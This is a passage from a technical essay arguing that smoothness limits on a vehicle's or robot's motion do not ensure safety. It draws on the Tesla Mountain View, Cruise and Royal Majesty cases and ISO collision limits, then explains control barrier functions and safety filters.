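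One reading per second is not enough to establish that the car complied with a limit on a half-second average. If the lateral acceleration only rose or only fell between one reading and the next, the half-second average stayed below about 2.3 m/s³, because the largest change between readings was 1.15 m/s² and at worst all of it happened within half a second. But the acceleration could also have swung by more than 2.5 m/s² and back between two readings, although nothing in the log suggests it did. Such a swing would have broken the limit without showing up in the table.

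Once the car was in the gore, its motion looked like ordinary driving. The magnitude of its lateral acceleration averaged 0.20 m/s² over the five readings after the steering input, compared with 0.16 m/s² over the nine readings before it, when the car was still in or near its lane. All five were below the 0.45 m/s² recorded 14.9 seconds before impact, during normal lane keeping.

Any limit strict enough to exclude the turn into the gore would also exclude a good deal of normal driving. A cap on lateral acceleration would have to be below 1.2 m/s² to catch the steering input, but a car at the same speed exceeds 1.2 m/s² on any bend with a radius of less than about 690 m. An ordinary lane change is just as hard to separate from the turn into the gore. If a car moves 3.6 m sideways over five seconds with a smoothly varying acceleration, the acceleration peaks at about 0.9 m/s² and the jerk at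 about 1.1 m/s³.

The Tesla crashed and killed its driver even though every reading in its log was well inside limits meant for comfortable steering. Nobody had relied on a comfort limit to keep the car out of the gore area, so the crash doesn't refute an actual safety argument.

### The lines the car was following

The investigators could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. The gore's right-hand line, which separated it from the carpool lane, was worn and faded over the first half of its length, while the left-hand line was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suggested to NTSB that the system had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, picked up a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The sun was also shining toward the camera from 6 degrees to the left, but the investigators could not determine how much this affected the camera. To a human eye, the glare was slight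 and the lines were easy to see.

According to the board's findings, as reported in *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020), Autosteer was following both lines of its own lane until about five seconds before the crash, when it lost them and began to follow lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it detected a right-hand line with high confidence and was tracking both edges of the gore, with the car near the middle. These times are somewhat imprecise, since the logged steering input came about a second before the system reportedly lost the lines.

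For the last few seconds, the car stayed between two lines, as a lane-keeping system should, but they were the wrong lines. A margin computed from them would have been measured in the wrong lane, and a requirement to stay between them would not have returned the car to the road. This also helps explain why the motion was so smooth, since a controller has little to correct once the car has settled between two lines.

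According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, Tesla engineer Akshay Phatak described the design similarly when he testified in July 2023 in a lawsuit over the crash. He said the system would follow the lane lines if they were clearly marked. Tesla's lawyers described the line at the crash site as "faded and nearly obliterated".

The gore had no stripes inside it on the day of the crash, and the state's highway department added them four months later. Tesla told the board that stripes would have made no difference to the car's software at the time, and the board concluded that their absence probably did not contribute to the crash.

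### The same turn on earlier drives

The driver's family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered the car toward the gore many times before. In a text message on 19 March, four days before the crash, the driver wrote that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

The NTSB checked 15 days of logs from the driver's morning drives and found two similar incidents, on 27 February and 19 March. The logs had no GPS positions, so the investigators inferred the location from his usual route and timing. Both times, Autosteer turned left and the driver, with his hands on the wheel, steered back to the right within two seconds. Wagman (2020), in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, reports that on 27 February the steering wheel turned 6 degrees toward the gore and was corrected 1.3 degrees the other way two seconds later.

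That was slightly more steering than on the day of the crash. A smoothness monitor that scored only Autosteer's own turns would have had no basis for rating the fatal one as the worst. On the earlier drives, the car did not hit the barrier because the driver was watching the road and steered back.

### What else went wrong

The NTSB gave two probable causes. Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the automation. The game was the frontmost application on his phone at the time of the crash, and data use in the preceding 11.5 minutes matched online play. The records could not show whether he was holding the phone.

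The board also listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The car monitored attention by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. At that speed, on a divided highway and behind another vehicle, it allowed three minutes without such a force before its first visual warning. The log recorded no force on the wheel for the final six seconds, far too short a time to trigger a warning. Three minutes is about 55 times as long as the half-degree drift takes to reach the marking.

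In June 2018, Tesla shortened the hands-off time allowed before a warning to 10 seconds at 90 mph and 60 seconds at 25 mph. European rules at the time of the report required a visual warning within 15 seconds. These limits may be short enough to keep drivers in the habit of holding the wheel, but all are too long to catch a half-degree drift.

The collision warning and emergency brakes failed to react because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, and the attenuator was not one. US government tests at the time used only vehicle-shaped targets and speeds of up to 45 mph.

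The attenuator was no longer working because another car had hit it 11 days earlier, at more than 75 mph. That driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage, and the state's highway department had long-standing problems repairing such equipment on time. The board attributed the severity of the Tesla driver's injuries to these failures and concluded that he would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been repaired.

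The crash had many causes, so it is poor evidence of how often lane-keeping systems drift. Several safeguards had to fail before the steering error became fatal. None of them limited abrupt motion, and repairing any one would have helped without making the steering smoother.

Tesla's software changes also concerned the car's surroundings and the driver's attention. One update was meant to help the vision software recognise poor and faded lane markings. Tesla released it nine days before the crash and tried 13 times to send it to this car, but the wireless connection was too poor. A later update warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel as soon as the system found an unusual lane line, or found no valid line and no vehicle ahead. It also added a warning and maximum braking when the car approached the end of the drivable space. Tesla intended this addition mainly to alert drivers and make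 impacts less severe, and did not expect it to prevent every crash at highway speed. The NTSB could not say whether the changes to the vision software and the hands-off warnings would have prevented this crash.

### Other departures at road splits and bends

Cars have also followed lane markings badly outside Mountain View. *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, quotes David Aylor, the institute's manager of active safety testing, who had driven many miles in a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. He had seen the car lose track of the markings and begin to drift, and cross lines without warning him to take over. He also pointed to a video by a driver in the Chicago area, who dropped his phone as his car was about to hit a median barrier where the road split.

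The American Automobile Association tested four cars with comparable systems in 2018, and the NTSB cites the results. The systems did best on open freeways, but most could not stay in their lane on curved stretches. A car that continues straight in a bend is therefore a realistic example.

A crash investigation by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a Honda that drifted off the road at the mouth of an exit ramp, where the right-hand lane line curved away to the right. The driver did not notice the drift and was unhurt when the front right corner of the car struck an attenuator. The crash avoidance systems were on but gave no warning. The car had driven over the lines at the mouth of the exit with them centred on its front, rather than crossing a painted line in the usual sense. A system triggered by crossing a line may have nothing to react to there, however far the car has strayed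 from its lane.

NHTSA began investigating Avride's fully automated driving system in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*). In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance from others. The parallel to Mountain View is looser because a badly chosen lane change can be abrupt as well as smooth. Still, the recall defines the defect by the distance to other vehicles, and a car can get too close at any level of jerk.

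## Slow collisions

Suppose a car rolls at a constant 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, toward a pedestrian who is standing 30 m ahead and facing away. The car's acceleration and jerk are zero for 30 seconds, until the bumper touches the pedestrian. The margin h, now the distance left, falls by one metre every second. The car at 30 m/s would close in on a truck in the same way if the truck were 30 m ahead and moving at 29 m/s.

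For nearly all of this time, the car could easily avoid the collision. Even with its jerk capped at 5 m/s³, it can stop from 1 m/s in about 0.45 m, so it could start braking with half a metre left. As with the drifting car, the cap allows the correction but does not require it.

### Speed at contact

Engineers who build robots to work beside people have a formula for how hard a collision will be. It comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/TS 15066 for short. As Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, set it out, the peak force of an impact is

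F = v√(μk), with μ = (1/m_r + 1/m_h)⁻¹,

where v is the relative speed at contact, k the stiffness of the body part, m_r the mass of the robot and m_h the mass of the body part. The formula treats the body part as a spring. The energy of the impact, ½μv², compresses the spring by a distance x until ½kx² = ½μv², and the force kx is then v√(μk).

The final speed is the only feature of the approach in the formula. A car that arrives at 1 m/s hits equally hard whether it rolled steadily for 30 seconds or lurched the whole way.

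The peak force also depends on whether the pedestrian can move freely. With the specification's values for a person's back (40 kg and 35,000 N/m), a 1,500 kg car at 1 m/s produces a peak force of about 1,200 N on someone who is free to move. If the person is standing against a wall, m_h is effectively infinite and the force rises to about 7,200 N, with the bumper pressed 21 cm into the body. The second figure is not a realistic prediction, because no human body behaves like a simple spring over 21 cm, but it shows that a car at walking pace can crush someone.

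Abrupt braking can make a collision less harmful by lowering the impact speed v. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had come out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car braked hard before contact, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. By the formula, this cut the peak force by about two thirds. A smoothness limit that ruled out hard braking would have made the impact worse. Waymo's own model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

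### Clamping by a slow robot arm

A low speed at contact does not make a collision safe if the machine keeps pushing. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) divides a robot collision into a brief impact and a second phase in which the force lasts only if the robot has clamped the body part against something.

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg (the part of its mass that acts at the point of contact) presses a hand against a table at 1 cm/s. Using the specification's stiffness of 75,000 N/m for the hand, the formula gives an impact force of less than 9 N. But if the motors keep the arm moving at the same speed, the force rises by 750 N every second. It passes 140 N after 0.19 seconds, when the arm has pressed less than 2 mm into the hand. The arm's jerk is zero while it crushes the hand, because its speed is constant.

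The standards therefore set separate limits for *transient* contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, and *quasi-static* contact, in which it traps the body part. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) give the limits for the back of the hand as 280 N for transient contact and 140 N for quasi-static contact in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, which they have since revised to follow the 2025 standard. The thresholds in the 2016 specification came from studies of when people begin to feel pain. The standards also limit pressure, which matters more than total force when a sharp edge makes contact, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains.

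Many collisions fall between transient and quasi-static contact. Most robots of this type back away as soon as they detect a contact, so a trapped hand may be under load for only a fraction of a second. Kirschner and colleagues found that the 2016 specification defined the two kinds of contact inconsistently, first by whether the body part could recoil and later by duration as well. They list five ways an engineer could assess a short contact with a trapped hand. The soft-skins study counts such a contact as transient, although the specification's first definition would make it quasi-static.

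The choice greatly affects how fast the robot may move. The table applies the formula to the 10 kg arm, with 0.6 kg as the mass of a free hand. The last row is only an illustration, because the specification gives no formula for quasi-static contact.

| How the engineer treats the contact | Force limit | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Transient, with the mass of a free hand | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
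| Transient, with a hand that cannot move | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |
| Quasi-static, with a hand that cannot move | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |

An engineer who uses the first row for a trapped hand would allow more than four times the speed at which the formula predicts 280 N.

In 2025, ISO moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for robot installations (*Robotics*, 2025). The contact limits are in an informative annex, so they are guidance. In September 2026, the standard gained formal recognition under EU machinery law, so a manufacturer that follows it can presume its machine meets the safety requirements the standard covers.

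The new edition also dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that engineers can validate only a whole application as collaborative. The trapped hand supports this change, because an arm that would harmlessly nudge a hand in open space can injure it against a table at the same speed and with the same smooth motion.

Rustler and colleagues tested a robot arm that estimates the force of each contact and stops only if the estimate exceeds the limit. In a mock pick-and-place task, this raised productivity by more than 45% compared with stopping at every touch. However, the system needs advance information about which obstacles would be clamped and which would swing away, and measurements of the arm's own motion cannot provide it.

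### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The woman was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and had paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s) before it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact. Deceleration peaked at 1.17 g, so this part of the crash was not smooth.

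About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6.1 m) at up to 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s) and came to a final stop 8.8 seconds after first contact. Its average speed over the seven seconds it was pulling over was about 0.9 m/s. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the maneuver "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". The woman survived with severe injuries.

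A jerk limit could not have ruled out this movement, because a car can start from rest, travel 6.1 m and stop again in 5.8 seconds with jerk capped at 1 m/s³. With a person under the car, any movement was dangerous, however gently it began.

The car pulled over because its software misclassified the collision. The software used the tracked positions of nearby objects to determine which part of the car had been hit. Just before contact, the woman was too close for the lidar sensors to detect much of her except one raised leg, and the software classified the impact as a side impact. It responded to side impacts by moving the car to the outermost lane and stopping there, out of traffic, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map caused the software to reject that position.

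A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. A wheel fault ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's motion, so the left rear wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software responded to the mismatch by stopping the car. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m), and that the stop was gradual and took another three seconds.

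Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent calculated that braking had to begin at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just when she landed in the lane. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman argues that an immediate response would have been enough, but that leaves no time for the software to detect her. His argument from the earlier warning signs is stronger. The Cruise car had tracked the woman as she stopped in the Nissan's path. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the car's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other.

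The pull-over is much less disputed. According to Cruise's engineering report, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for confirmation from a remote operator would have prevented the dragging entirely. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

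In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software running on 950 driverless cars. NHTSA quotes the company's statement that a car with the updated software "would have remained stationary" in the October crash.

### The Royal Majesty

A steady drift can continue for more than a day before it does damage. On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed route and corrected for wind and current, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, according to NTSB (1997), the antenna cable had separated enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning. It then estimated the ship's position from speed and compass heading, which do not reveal sideways drift. The autopilot's software was not designed to detect the switch, so it kept steering by the estimates.

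The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a calm voyage. The ship held a course of about 336 degrees, and on the second day it was making 14.1 knots (7.3 m/s) in a light wind. The wind and sea pushed it west-southwest, almost at right angles to its course. It ran aground at 22:25 on 10 June on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

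The ship drifted that distance over roughly 33 hours, at an average sideways speed of about 0.26 m/s, the same as in the car's half-degree drift. The car reached its lane marking within seconds, but the ship had miles of open water beside it, so the same drift took more than a day to cause harm. The second officer reported no sudden movement until about 22:20, when the ship veered to port and then sharply to starboard.

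Earlier that evening, the bridge displays had shown the ship within 200 m of its intended track, because they used the same false positions. The receiver had signalled the switch with a one-second series of chirps and the letters "DR" on a small screen, which the officers testified they did not see. Nobody had connected an external alarm. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer did not act on the reports. Because the GPS showed the ship on track, he also told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not.

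The ship also carried a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which gave the correct position after the grounding. The navigator expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda. The drift was about half a mile per hour, so it could have stayed within that normal difference for the first two hours, but a comparison after that should have revealed it. The chief officer testified that he compared the systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about one mile. This is hard to reconcile with the NTSB account, since a steady drift would have put the ship about 14 miles off by then.

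## Control barrier functions: limiting the speed of approach to danger

The Royal Majesty's long drift illustrates that a system can safely approach an edge only as fast as the remaining margin allows, so a limit meant to prevent harm has to include that margin. Control engineers build such limits from a *control barrier function*, a function h that measures the margin and for which some available action always keeps the approach slow enough for the margin left.

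### Why a check at the edge comes too late

The simplest safety requirement is the state constraint h(x) ≥ 0, which for the car means that neither side is over a marking. A controller that acts only when this constraint is about to fail acts too late. When the half-degree drift brings the car to the marking, the margin is zero and still shrinking at 0.26 m/s. If the controller limits lateral jerk to 5 m/s³, the car moves another 6 cm sideways before the drift stops. With a heading error of 2 degrees, it ends up 48 cm over the line.

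In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, at Osaka, worked out what must hold at the edge if trajectories are never to cross it. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, have put the German original into English. Nagumo's theorems cover closed sets in general and don't need a margin function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the version that engineers use. Take a system dx/dt = f(x), where f already includes the controller. Every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays there if and only if

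dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h(x) = 0.

By the chain rule, dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x), where the gradient ∇h points in the direction h rises fastest. So at the edge, the motion may point inward or along the edge, but not outward. A set that no trajectory leaves is *forward invariant*.

(The margin 0.85 − |y| has a corner in the middle of the lane, where it has no derivative. The car therefore needs a separate margin for each marking, 0.85 − y on the left and 0.85 + y on the right. The examples below use the left one.)

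The theorem assumes, among other things, that the gradient of h does not vanish at the edge of the set. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, give the counterexample h = x³ with dx/dt = −1. At x = 0 the time derivative of h is −3x² = 0, which meets Nagumo's condition, yet x passes through zero and leaves the set. The same would happen in the lane if an engineer used the cubed margin (0.85 − y)³. This margin is positive inside the marking, zero at it and negative beyond it, but its time derivative at the marking is zero at any sideways speed, so the drifting car would pass the test as it crossed the line.

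The motion also has to be regular enough near the edge of the set. Nagumo's condition for this is |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ K|x − x*|, where x is a state outside the set and x* is the nearest state in it. The condition fails if the margin obeys dh/dt = −√|h|. A margin of zero can then stay at zero, but it can also fall as h = −t²/4, because both solve the equation. Nagumo's inequality is a Lipschitz condition, and it does contribute to safety here. But any finite K is enough, so making K smaller does not make the car safer.

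Nagumo's condition is useful for checking a finished controller but not for designing one. A controller that obeyed it only at the edge would have to cut the sideways speed from 0.26 m/s to zero instantly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that methods that act only at the edge produce discontinuous commands and may *chatter*, or switch rapidly back and forth. Such a safety rule can bring back the jitter that smoothness limits were meant to remove.

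Some earlier barrier methods were overly strict, requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 in every state. Under that rule, a car 0.4 m left of the middle could not move any further left, even with 0.45 m to spare, and if it moved closer to the middle, it could not move back.

### The barrier condition

The modern condition lies between these extremes:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The speed of approach to the edge, −dh/dt, may be at most α(h), so the limit falls as the margin h shrinks. At the edge, the condition becomes Nagumo's.

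Most of this theory assumes a system of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f now describes what happens without any action and g describes the effect of the action u. Then

dh/dt = ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u,

and h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available u makes this at least −α(h).

The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant γ > 0 in units of 1/s. The proof that the car then stays in its lane takes two lines. Multiply the margin by e^(γt) and differentiate:

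d/dt (e^(γt) h) = e^(γt) (dh/dt + γh) ≥ 0.

The product never decreases, so e^(γt) h(t) ≥ h(0), and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt).

A margin that starts positive can shrink toward zero but cannot reach it in finite time. The argument doesn't use the gradient of h, so it also works for the cubed margin, where Nagumo's test failed. A trajectory drifting toward the line at speed v violates the condition on the cubed margin once 0.85 − y drops below 3v/γ, well before it reaches the line.

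For other choices of α, the proof compares h with a quantity w that starts at zero and obeys dw/dt = −α(w). Konda and colleagues prove that h cannot fall below the lowest solution for w, so h stays non-negative if that solution does.

Using the barrier condition in place of Nagumo's loses little. If a controller keeps a system in a closed and bounded safe set forever, then for each margin r there is a maximum speed of approach among the states whose margin is r or less. By Nagumo's theorem, that speed is not positive at r = 0, and any suitable α that never falls below it satisfies the barrier condition. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues gives this argument and an example of how it fails on an unbounded set, where the approach speed at a given margin may have no maximum.

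If α is also defined for negative margins, the condition requires a system outside the safe set to move back toward it. For example, a car 0.2 m over the line has h = −0.2 m, and with γ = 0.5 per second it must return at 0.1 m/s or faster. Nagumo's condition applies only on the edge of the safe set, so it places no requirement on this car.

A digital controller acts in steps, and for it the condition becomes

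h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − a) h(x(k)), with 0 < a < 1.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove invariance for this version in one line in *Certificated Actor-Critic*. The next margin is at least (1 − a) times h(x(k)), so it can't be negative if h(x(k)) isn't. With γ = 0.5 per second and ten decisions a second, a is about 0.05. The car may therefore use up at most 5% of its remaining margin in each step, which is 4 cm when it is in the middle of the lane and 5 mm when 10 cm is left. This version guarantees a nonnegative margin only at the moments of decision, so the steps have to be short compared with the motion.

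### A minimum time to the edge

The linear condition has a simple interpretation. Let v = −dh/dt be the speed of approach. For v > 0, the requirement v ≤ γh is the same as

h / v ≥ 1/γ.

The left side is the time the system would take to reach the edge if it kept its current speed. So with γ = 0.5 per second, the car must always be at least 2 seconds from the marking.

Traffic engineers already use the ratio h/v under other names. If h is the gap to the vehicle ahead, v is the closing speed and h/v is the *time to collision*. If h is the distance to the lane marking, h/v is the simplest form of the *time to lane crossing*.

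| Margin left | Fastest approach permitted with γ = 0.5 per second | Heading error that produces it at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 m | 0.43 m/s | 0.81° |
| 0.52 m | 0.26 m/s | 0.50° |
| 0.25 m | 0.13 m/s | 0.24° |
| 0.10 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.10° |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0° |

A jerk limit would be the same in every row of this table. The barrier condition allows a drift of 0.26 m/s in the middle of the lane but not 0.2 m from the line, so even the jerk-free drift at 0.1 m/s breaks the condition after 6.5 seconds, when 0.2 m of margin is left. Any steady drift breaks the condition 1/γ before it reaches the edge, which is 2 seconds here.

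Conversely, a trajectory that isn't smooth can satisfy the barrier condition. The car that flips its front wheels from side to side never moves sideways faster than about 0.28 m/s, and the condition allows about 0.42 m/s near the middle of the lane.

The same condition prevents the slow collision. Suppose a car is rolling at 1 m/s toward a pedestrian 30 m away, and its speed may be at most half the remaining gap per second. The car may keep its speed for 28 seconds, until the gap is 2 m. It must then slow down steadily as the gap shrinks, so it never touches the pedestrian. In practice, an engineer would subtract a minimum gap from h, because otherwise the car would creep to within millimetres of the pedestrian.

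The guarantee is only as good as the margin function h. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the truck, 30 m ahead, at 29 m/s. The time to collision is 30 seconds. If h is the gap and γ = 0.5, the car may keep closing at 1 m/s until it is 2 m behind the truck. Few people would call a 2 m gap safe at motorway speed, since the truck might brake. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues instead uses *time headway*, which is the gap D divided by the following car's speed v_f. Its margin, h = D − 1.8v_f, is based on the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h. At 30 m/s this requires a gap of 54 m, so the car 30 m behind the truck is already outside the safe set.

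### The half-degree drift with a barrier condition

With γ = 0.5 per second, the car half a degree off course may keep drifting at 0.26 m/s while its margin is at least 0.26/0.5 = 0.52 m. It starts with 0.85 m and reaches 0.52 m after about 1.2 seconds. If the controller then slows the drift only as much as the condition requires, the margin follows

h(t) = 0.52 e^(−0.5(t − 1.2)).

At 3.2 seconds, when the uncorrected car crosses the line, this car is still 19 cm short of it. The gap shrinks to about 5 cm at 6 seconds and about 7 mm at 10 seconds, but the car never crosses the line.

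The correction is gentle. When it begins, the sideways drift has to slow at γv = 0.13 m/s², which takes about 0.02 degrees of front-wheel angle. Even if the controller applies that acceleration within one 0.1-second step, the jerk is only about 1.3 m/s³. The car can easily satisfy both a smoothness limit and the barrier condition here, because the barrier condition makes it act early.

A car that ends up 7 mm from the line is still being driven badly. The barrier condition only keeps the car inside the safe set, and something else has to bring it back to the middle of the lane. The likely error in a measured position is also much larger than a few millimetres, so an engineer would place the edge of the safe set some distance inside the line.

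The condition also gives enough warning when the car drives straight on in a bend with a radius of 1,000 m. The car violates it after about 0.4 seconds, when it still has 0.77 m of margin but is approaching the line at 0.38 m/s. A correction within the caps on acceleration and jerk has to begin within about 0.9 seconds, which leaves half a second to spare.

### The safety filter

The barrier condition does not have to come from the controller that does the driving. Engineers often leave that controller alone and add a *safety filter*, which receives the proposed action u₀ and replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the condition:

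minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² over u, subject to ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. Computers solve such problems quickly and reliably. The constraint is linear because the state is already known when u is chosen, so u is the only unknown.

With a single constraint and no limits on u, the solution is a formula, which Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, give in a slightly more general form. Write b = ∇h · g(x) for the effect of the action on the margin, and a = ∇h · f(x) + bu₀ + α(h) for the amount by which the proposed action satisfies the condition. If a ≥ 0, the filter passes u₀ on unchanged. If a < 0, it outputs

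u = u₀ − a bᵀ / ‖b‖².

Suppose for now that the controller can set the car's sideways velocity directly, and that it proposes 0.26 m/s toward the line with 0.30 m of margin left. The condition allows at most 0.15 m/s. Here b = −1 and a = −0.26 + 0.15 = −0.11, so the filter outputs 0.15 m/s. The filter would leave the proposed velocity unchanged if 0.60 m were left or if the car were moving away from the line at that velocity.

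Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe a hardware test on a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. The safe set limited its tilt to 15 degrees either way. The researchers set the ordinary controller to follow a tilt that swung beyond this limit, and the machine stayed within the limit only when the filter was on. When they kicked the machine, it fell over unless the filter was on. A small onboard computer solved the quadratic program in 0.4 milliseconds on average. Because the motors have limited voltage, the researchers could not use the tilt limit itself as the barrier and first had to compute a smaller safe set.

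The same program can include a performance goal as a soft constraint. In the 2016 paper's cruise-control example, holding the chosen speed is a soft constraint and keeping the headway is a hard one. When the two conflict, the program relaxes the speed goal. In one simulation, the car started 150 m behind a vehicle moving at 10 m/s, with a target speed of 22 m/s. The headway margin stayed positive, but the car exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration because the program did not limit the force on the wheels.

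The filter's output can still be smooth in the sense that it is a Lipschitz function of the state. Ames and colleagues prove this for their program if the system, the barrier and the cost are locally Lipschitz and the action always affects the barrier. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) also gives conditions for it. The property matters because the invariance theorem for controlled systems assumes a Lipschitz controller, and because it prevents the chattering caused by methods that act only at the edge. However, the 2016 proof does not cover the program once it includes limits on the action.

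A filter also picks the best action for the present moment only. A robot heading for a goal behind an obstacle may stop in front of the obstacle and stay there, because every small change of direction is worse by the filter's criterion than standing still. The robot avoids a collision but never reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes the general problem that the program itself can create unwanted resting points.

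### When the controller can change only acceleration

Steering a real car changes its sideways acceleration, which changes its sideways velocity only over time. For h = 0.85 − y, the derivative is dh/dt = −dy/dt, which contains no steering angle, so the filter cannot adjust it directly. The steering angle first appears in the second derivative. The number of times h must be differentiated before the action appears is called the *relative degree*, which is two here.

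Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, solve this by applying the barrier condition repeatedly. For relative degree two and linear α, define a new margin

ψ = dh/dt + γ₁h,

which is positive when the car satisfies the ordinary barrier condition with some room to spare. Then require the barrier condition for ψ itself, dψ/dt ≥ −γ₂ψ. Written out, this is

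d²h/dt² + (γ₁ + γ₂) dh/dt + γ₁γ₂h ≥ 0,

and it contains the steering angle.

The proof uses the exponential argument twice. If ψ starts non-negative, then ψ(t) ≥ ψ(0)e^(−γ₂t) ≥ 0. Because ψ ≥ 0 means that dh/dt ≥ −γ₁h, it follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γ₁t). The car must therefore start with both h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0. The second condition means that, at its starting speed, the car would take at least a time 1/γ₁ to reach the marking. As *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes, the guarantee covers only states that meet all the starting conditions, not the whole original safe set.

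For γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 2 per second, the condition is

d²h/dt² + 2.5 dh/dt + h ≥ 0.

During the steady half-degree drift, the second derivative is zero and dh/dt is −0.26 m/s, so the condition holds until the margin has fallen to 2.5 × 0.26 ≈ 0.65 m. The car reaches that margin after about 0.75 seconds, half a second sooner than it would reach the limit under the first-order condition. The extra time lets the acceleration build up from zero. If the controller makes only the correction the condition requires, the acceleration back toward the middle peaks at 0.08 m/s² and the jerk never exceeds about 0.26 m/s³, a twentieth of the 5 m/s³ cap. When the uncorrected car crosses the line, the corrected one still has 0.20 m of margin.

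The starting condition is easy to overlook, but if it isn't met, the car can cross the marking even while the second-order inequality holds. Suppose the filter is switched on when the car is 0.10 m from the marking and approaching at 0.52 m/s, the speed produced by a heading error of one degree. If the controller only just satisfies the inequality, the car crosses after about a quarter of a second and goes 9 cm over before it starts to return.

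However, starting at least 1/γ₂ = 0.5 seconds from the line, rather than 2 seconds, is enough. Swapping γ₁ and γ₂ leaves the second-order inequality unchanged, so the same proof works with their roles reversed. A centred car with a heading error of one degree is 1.6 seconds from the line, so the controller can still keep it in the lane. The car 0.10 m from the line has only 0.19 seconds, which is less than either margin.

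The second-order condition is stricter than staying in the lane requires. In the middle of the lane, with no sideways speed, it allows at most 0.85 m/s² of acceleration toward either marking. The car with the flipping wheels reaches 5.6 m/s², so the filter would block this motion even though the car never comes near a line, because the filter has to act before the outcome is known. A car that carries straight on into the 1,000 m bend breaks the second-order condition at the start of the bend, 0.4 seconds before it breaks the first-order one.

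### Choosing α

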